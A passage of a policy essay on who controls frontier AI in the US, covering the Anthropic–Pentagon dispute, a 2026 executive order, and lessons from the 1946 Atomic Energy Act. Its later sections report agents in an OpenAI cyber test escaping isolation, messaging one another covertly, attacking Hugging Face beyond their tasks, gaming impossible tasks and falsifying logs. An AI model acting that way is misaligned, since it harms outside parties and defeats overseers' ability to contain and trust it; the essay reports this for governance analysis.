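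Genesis is meant to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, fusion, critical materials and semiconductors, a much narrower goal than AGI. The companies take part as collaborators, and the energy secretary gains no authority over their frontier models. The secretary's control over Genesis is also limited, because the president's science adviser coordinates the work across the government.

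Genesis could still make the department a stronger candidate to host an AGI project, since it is already bringing together computers, data and staff. But the project would share the department with the NNSA, which manages nuclear weapons, accounts for a large part of the department's budget and runs three of its 17 national laboratories.

### The Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is a large customer for frontier models. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. In May 2026 it made new agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

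Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the adoption of AI across the department. In autumn 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The new name is misleading, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, while the office mostly brings existing AI into military use. Its best-known programme is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programmes and partnerships would continue as before.

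The office has become harder for outsiders to follow. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions also listed other officials. The Pentagon would not say who was running Maven, and an anonymous source said the Army colonel in charge of it had left the post. The department may have told Congress more than it told reporters, but a former military official and a former Pentagon executive both said people who depend on Maven need to know who is responsible for it.

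The same office also contains the division that is supposed to make sure the military uses AI responsibly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on that division on 14 October. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, gives the main findings:

- In February the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts.
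- In April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.
- The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

Officials told the GAO that the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. This is a partial excuse, since such guidance is also safety work. The staffing figure was eight months old when the GAO published it, and vacancies don't prove that any particular system is unsafe. But seven empty posts out of ten is a lot for a department that was putting eight companies' technology on its secret networks.

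### Who tests the companies' models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's full text, three departments share the lead on frontier models: Treasury, Defense (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days to set up a system that works like this:

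1. The departments develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A company that is developing a model can ask the government whether it meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
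5. The company and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen their defences.

The last section of this plan rules out using it to create a compulsory licence or permit. A company can therefore decline to take part, and a participating company could offer less than 30 days. The requested period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

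| Body | Role in the June order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead on the framework; helps set up a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| NSA, in the Defense Department | Joint lead; its director decides which models are covered |
| CISA, in Homeland Security | Joint lead; advises the NSA director; issues cyber defence directives to civilian agencies |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology, in Commerce | Consulted on the framework |
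| White House cyber and science advisers | Consulted on the framework and on which models are covered |

The most important decision belongs to the NSA's director, who has traditionally been a general or an admiral. The director does not have to consult Commerce about a particular model, even though Commerce has the government's main civilian agency for technical standards. This makes some sense for hacking, which the NSA knows more about than Commerce does, but the tests cover only cyber abilities. A model would not meet the threshold just because it helped people make biological weapons or because its developers could not control it.

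Although the order is voluntary and frontier models need no license, the government can still take one out of use. That same month, it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

### The September order and accord

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the order, which changed no existing AI regulation. Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law.

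The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

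David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations without saying what they would contain. For now, the companies still write the safety rules and choose how to enforce them, though under more public pressure than before. An outside evaluator can report a problem, but the accord does not require any official to act on the report.

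A week earlier Trump had suggested an "AI Force". *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) quotes him as saying "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows!" The name suggests a military service like the Space Force, but helping an industry and watching over it are also the two jobs that Congress gave the AEC in 1954.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

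The hardest test of who controls frontier AI has been a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance.

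In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic kept them because it thought that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department in January to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

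Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

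Hegseth's second threat, to make a company supply its product on terms it had rejected, went well beyond the priority rating that the 2024 congressional commission wanted for an AGI project. If the courts had allowed this, the department could have set its own terms for using a frontier model without owning the model or paying to develop it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then chose the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

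### Each side's case

The department's main argument was that it could not rely on a model whose maker might restrict it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's weights and safeguards, and wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The executive's question made him doubt that the software would keep working. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the exchange reflected a misunderstanding.

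Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It said it had no back door or remote switch to turn Claude off and could not see how the department was using Claude Gov. It also said its limits were only promises in a contract, which it had no technical means to enforce, and that it had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

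Anthropic went to court twice because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. By then the government had retreated from its argument about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. She thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, because that law would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The department had also kept negotiating after announcing the designation, and told Anthropic that they were "very close".

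On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the second law, passed in 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a company could be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive if it could manipulate a product to deny the customer its use. He accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version and that the department could not keep using an old one forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make military operations fail.

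Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at sabotage and deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

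The two rulings can both stand for now. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about it. But the judges disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority in Washington thought the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and found no link to the company's public campaigning.

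The majority's explanation fits the decision to take Claude out of military systems fairly well. A department that wants to use a model for anything lawful has an obvious reason to drop a supplier that refuses some of those uses, and Lin agreed that the department could choose another. Hegseth's two threats also contradict each other less than Lin suggested, since forcing a supplier to agree and replacing it are both ways to avoid needing its consent. But the majority's explanation does not show why a defence contractor should be barred from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, or why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude. Those measures would not have made any military operation more reliable, so retaliation seems a better explanation for them.

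### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

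A win might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. By September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it was about to move the rest. The companies that signed in May had accepted lawful operational use. In June Trump issued a memorandum that requires suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. The Defense Department has therefore largely got the terms of use it wanted, but the companies still own and train the models.

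Civilians led both sides of the dispute, so it does not fit the old picture of soldiers against civilians. Trump, Hegseth and Michael are all civilian officials, and Amodei runs a private company. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Neither Congress nor any civilian safety agency had set a rule that could have settled the dispute over the two uses, so Anthropic relied on its contract and the department on its purchasing power.

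### What Congress has before it

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would give the Defense Department much more information about its AI suppliers. It would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, with some exceptions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose:

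- who can reach a model's weights and training
- any theft, sabotage or unauthorised access
- cases where a model evaded its safeguards or took worrying actions that nobody had asked for

They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

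These duties would be firmer than any in the June order or the September accord. However, the government would collect safety information mainly as a customer. A company that sold little to the military could escape the rules, and the bill might not cover Anthropic now that the department has cancelled its contracts. The department would also be learning about dangerous behaviour in models it was eager to use. The bill's security guidance for companies would be voluntary.

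The bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress convenes in January 2027. Its sponsors could still try to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s.

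## Which parts of the 1946 settlement carry over to AGI

The bill now before Congress would make AI companies tell the Defense Department more about their models. Congress went much further in 1946. It established state ownership, gave civilians custody of the bombs, and created a military liaison committee and a joint congressional committee. In 1974 it added a separate safety regulator. A Congress that wanted a national AGI project could adopt any of these five measures without the others.

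It makes sense to judge each part of the 1946 settlement separately. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early atomic years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise studying how events unfolded instead of relying on the outcome. For example, no officer ever used an American nuclear weapon without permission, but this doesn't show that every part of the 1946 law helped, or that any part would work for AI.

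### How AGI differs from the bomb

In 1946 the government already owned nearly everything that mattered. The Act promised compensation to anyone who privately owned fissionable material or held a patent on making it, but there can't have been many such people.

Companies own today's frontier AI. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at the valuations they hoped for in September 2026 would cost at least $3.4 trillion, enough to fund an Apollo-scale programme for 34 years.

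*Against historic normalization* (Tooze 2026) argues that this difference in political economy makes the Manhattan Project a misleading comparison. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the project would not have crashed the stock market. An official who halted a major AI company's training runs might well cause a crash, which the AEC's reactor advisers never had to worry about.

*Who should hold the keys?* (Berger, 2026) is one of the few pieces that apply the 1946 Act itself to AI. In it, Marshall Herskovitz, in conversation with Berger, points out that private companies did much of the atomic work too, under federal control, and that the country still led the world. He is right about the companies, but DuPont and Tennessee Eastman built and ran plants with government money and had no other buyer for the product. Their example is useful for designing a new project because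 it shows that a government can own a technology while companies manage it, but it doesn't show how a government could take over companies that raised their own money and have millions of customers.

AI also has far more uses than atomic energy had in 1946. Hardly anyone outside the weapons programme was using atomic energy then, so very slow rules were workable. Before the AEC could license a new industrial use, it had to write a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president sent the report to Congress, and the AEC then had to wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. The same rule for AI would require a separate report for every job that people already give to models, such as tutoring or preparing tax returns.

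AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs too much from nuclear technology for the analogy to be a sound basis for policy. This is a good argument against governing all of AI like atomic energy, but it is weaker against governing one very capable government model that way, because Congress could write rules for that project without applying them to the rest of the industry.

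Bomb material was scarce. Making it took plants like Oak Ridge and Hanford, and each bomb needed its own plutonium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this with AI models, which spread easily once someone releases the weights. The closest thing to fissile material in AI is probably the advanced chips used to train models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals to control these chips, since they are physical objects that only a few companies make. But chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than fissile material. Controlling them also does much less good once a finished model's weights are public.

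Finally, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using computer tools, can do things nobody asked for, whereas a bomb does nothing until something sets it off. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of its models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

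METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what outside researchers found when OpenAI let them examine the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been trying to cheat because their tasks were, by mistake, impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

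The agents were already taking part in a hacking exercise, so the incident is weaker evidence about how they would behave in ordinary work, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The drafters of the 1946 Act worried about people who might steal, leak or misuse atomic material. Guards at an AEC storage site did not have to consider that a bomb might try to escape. They could also trust their own records, whereas in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had succeeded in falsifying part of the record of what they did, though only on a small scale.

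Hugging Face's defence also showed how widely AI has spread. According to Fortune (2026), the company first tried to use an AI lab's model against the attackers, but the model's safety restrictions interfered, so it switched to an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In 1946 there was no alternative supplier of atomic bombs, because only the American government had them.

### The five devices

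| Device | What it did for atomic energy | Nearest AGI counterpart | Is the condition that made it work present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The AEC decided who could have fissionable material and could take it back. | Government ownership of the project's weights and data centres | For a new project, yes; for companies' models, no |
| Separate custody | An officer who wanted to use a bomb needed its core from a civilian agency. | A civilian agency that keeps the weights and runs the model for other users | Only while no copy leaves the agency |
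| Military liaison body | The services learned about weapons work and could appeal to the president. | A defense committee with the same rights in a civilian AGI agency | Partly, because military uses are hard to separate from others |
| Dedicated congressional committee | Eighteen members of Congress had a legal right to know what the AEC was doing. | A joint committee for the AGI project | For a single project, yes; for AI as a whole, no |
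| Independent safety regulator | Officials who did not promote nuclear power decided whether plants were safe enough to run. | A board that can refuse training runs and new uses | Partly, because experts exist but good measures of risk mostly don't |

One of the most useful parts of state ownership was the power to take material back. The Act required the AEC to recall fissionable material from any borrower who broke its safety rules or used the material for an undisclosed purpose. A government that lent out copies of a model's weights could order borrowers to delete them, but it would have trouble checking that they had. It could keep much the same power by holding the weights on its own computers and giving users remote access, which it could cut off if they broke the rules. Companies already sell access to many of their models this way.

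From the start, a new project could own every model it trained. But if it owned only those models, it would have rivals, which the AEC did not, and a customer it turned away could go to another supplier.

Civilian custody worked because a bomb's core was a single object in one place, but it lasted only until the military needed to fire quickly and engineers began sealing the cores inside the weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra bombs add little to a country's strength once it can retaliate after a surprise attack, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. That is a reason to expect even more pressure over AI, and the civilians holding the weights would probably face new requests with every new model.

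Congress could create a liaison committee with a few lines of law, but limiting what it covered would be difficult. The 1946 committee could judge for itself which matters were military, but atomic energy had a fairly distinct military part, which a general-purpose model lacks. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in an enemy's software, so officers could fairly claim an interest in almost everything the agency did.

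The military would also need the civilian agency less than it needed the AEC. The military could get bombs only from the AEC, but it can already buy AI from several companies.

The 1946 settlement also required the armed services to tell the AEC about their own atomic work, a duty that might be more valuable now. A civilian agency with the same right to information would know what the military was doing with advanced models, including those it bought from companies.

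A joint congressional committee works best when one agency does most of the work it oversees. The order of June 2026 alone gives three departments the lead on frontier models, and several others buy, test or use them. A committee for a single national project would be much easier to set up than one for all of AI, which would have to take jurisdiction from most of the other committees in Congress.

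A joint congressional committee on AGI would be most valuable for its access to secrets. In its first report, in January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission warned Congress that security would limit what it could publish, but promised to report to the Joint Committee in the meantime, orally and in writing. An AGI project would probably have a similar gap between its public and secret reports. Enthusiasm made the old committee a poor critic, and Congress would have to guard against the same problem in a new one. It could rotate the members so that fewer came to think of the project as their own.

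The safety regulator is probably the arrangement most worth copying, although it was not part of the 1946 settlement and still had little authority over weapons plants after 1975. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

In 1954 a separate reactor regulator would have struggled to find staff. AI already has independent experts, but they often depend on the companies for access. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI looking into the Hugging Face attack. The company had planned for two days. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate, excluded its planned fixes from their work and could remove non-public information from their report.

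METR found OpenAI forthcoming and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have that worry. It could also spend longer investigating, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

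A regulator with access would still not know how large the risk was. Several of the studies that Hatz reviews recommend that developers show that their risks are below a limit fixed in advance, as nuclear operators must. Sandia's engineers could test a safety switch until they were confident that it would fail less than one time in a thousand, but nobody can test a frontier model in every situation it might meet. Even the records are hard to check. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

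The AEC's reactor committee had little data in 1947 either, so it imagined worse accidents than the designers had. A regulator could do the same with an AGI project. Before the July tests, for instance, it could have asked OpenAI what would happen if the agents found a way to communicate. This method makes developers explain what they are relying on, though it doesn't give a probability.

### A request for an unrestricted copy

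Suppose Congress passes a law that keeps the wording of the 1946 Act but replaces bombs and fissionable material with model weights. A civilian commission trains a very capable model. The defense department then asks for a copy of the full weights, without the training that makes the model refuse some requests, to run on its own computers.

The commission would own the model's weights, even if a company ran the data centre. The officers on the liaison committee would probably know about the model, because the commission would have to keep them fully informed of anything they considered military.

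The commissioners could refuse the request by a majority vote. The company could not refuse it, and the commission's scientific advisers could only object. If the commissioners refused, the officers could ask the defense secretary to take the matter to the president, whose decision would be final. The president could also order the delivery without waiting for an appeal, as Truman did with the bombs in 1951.

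The joint committee in Congress would have a right to know about the request, but the 1946 Act set no deadline for telling the committee and gave it no power to delay a delivery. The public would learn very little, since technical information about the model would automatically be secret.

The commission would also judge the risk, using safety rules it had written for a model it had trained. If the president ordered the delivery, the law would not require anyone to assess the risk. The AEC had a duty to recall material from careless researchers, doctors and licence holders, but the section on deliveries to the armed forces included no such duty.

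The old law therefore covers every step, but it begins to fail once the department has its copy. When the civilians first transferred complete bombs, in 1951, they gave up only about 2 percent of the stockpile. A single copy of the weights would give the department everything the commission had. The commission would still have the original, but it could not tell from it how many other copies existed. The department could run as many copies at once as it had chips for. If a later president ordered the department to give the model back, the commission would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy.

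Each new site would also give thieves another target. Suppose every site that holds the weights has a chance p of losing them to a spy in a given year, and that the risks are independent. With n sites, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each site independently has a 2 percent chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 4 percent with two sites and about 18 percent with ten. Stealing one bomb from one of ten depots would leave the country with nearly all its weapons and the thief with only one, whereas copying the weights at any one of ten sites would give the thief the whole model.

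The 1946 system also depended on separating possession from use. Soldiers could guard and maintain a bomb for years without using it, because its use was a single event that needed a special order. A model is useful only while it is running, and the department would want it running all day to write software, summarise intelligence and plan operations. No president could approve each request, so delivering a copy of the model would hand the department most decisions about its use. If the commission left restrictions in the copy, the department's engineers could probably remove them with further training.

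In one respect, though, civilians could keep control of AI more easily than they kept control of the bomb. The Air Force had to take a bomb out of the AEC's vault to use it, but the military could use a model while it stayed on the commission's computers. The commission could limit and record what the model did, and stop the service if something went wrong.

Officers would object to this, as they did to the AEC's custodians at bomber bases. The connection might fail in a war, and civilians could learn about secret operations from the requests. The commission could also cut the department off, which is what Hegseth's department feared from Anthropic. The objection about being cut off is weaker against a public agency that the president can overrule. Losing the connection is a harder problem, because a ship that must keep working without contact would need its own copy, as missile submarines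 needed their own warheads.

A law written for AI would have to treat access and copies separately. It could let the president order access at once, as the 1946 Act did with bombs. Before any copy left the commission's computers, it could require a safety review from outside the commission and notice to Congress. Ships and remote bases could receive copies of less capable models. These rules would not stop a determined president, but they would give other people time to object before a transfer that nobody could reliably undo.

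### Is the comparison worth making?

Gibbons notes that analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things, and that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. She thinks writers have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

Gibbons's warning about giving one person so much responsibility applies to both technologies, but she says the harm would happen differently. A president who orders a nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour. The head of a company who releases a model might cause harm much later, when strangers use it to attack power grids or make biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to such a release. The 1946 Act doesn't have one either. It covers making, lending and delivering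 atomic material, but nobody in Congress imagined that the AEC might give a working weapon to everyone at once. A law for an AGI project would therefore need a new rule on release.

Gibbons argues that a closer look at all three parts shows why the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The Manhattan Project framing doesn't suit that aim very well, since the original was a wartime race, but officials still use it. For example, in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the competition over AI "Manhattan Project 2".

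Tooze complains more broadly that people tend to choose historical comparisons that end well. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and they know that the arms race did not end in a nuclear war. This could easily make the 1946 settlement look wiser than it was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that its drafters also had the advantage of working after everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. The dangers of AI may not be so visible before governments have to act.

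Hatz makes the best case for continuing to use the comparison. After reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history, she finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ a great deal. Nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. People can also learn from it what won't work, including when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, as with the trouble with custody in the example above.

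Her sample overrepresents people who find the comparison useful, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. But her argument doesn't depend on how many people hold that view, and it is a good reason to study the 1946 Act. Someone drafting a new law would still have to check whether each clause carries over to AGI.

Others use the comparison more narrowly. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, looks to the Manhattan Project scientists to understand why people at AI companies keep building something they think could destroy civilisation, and finds that the two groups' reasons sound similar. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, wants to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to keep humans accountable for AI. Accountability was fairly simple for a bomb, since someone had to give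 the order. It is harder for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined and no person ordered. A law could still hold someone responsible for the agents' actions, such as the official who approved the test.

Berger raised a more basic doubt with Herskovitz, that people can't write controls for something smarter than they are. If this is right, no host agency could contain AGI for long, and the choice between a civilian and a military one would matter less. But most of the 1946 Act was about controlling people. It settled who owned the material, who had to be told about it and who could order its delivery. Officials in an AGI project would need rules on all three even if they never found a reliable way to control the model.
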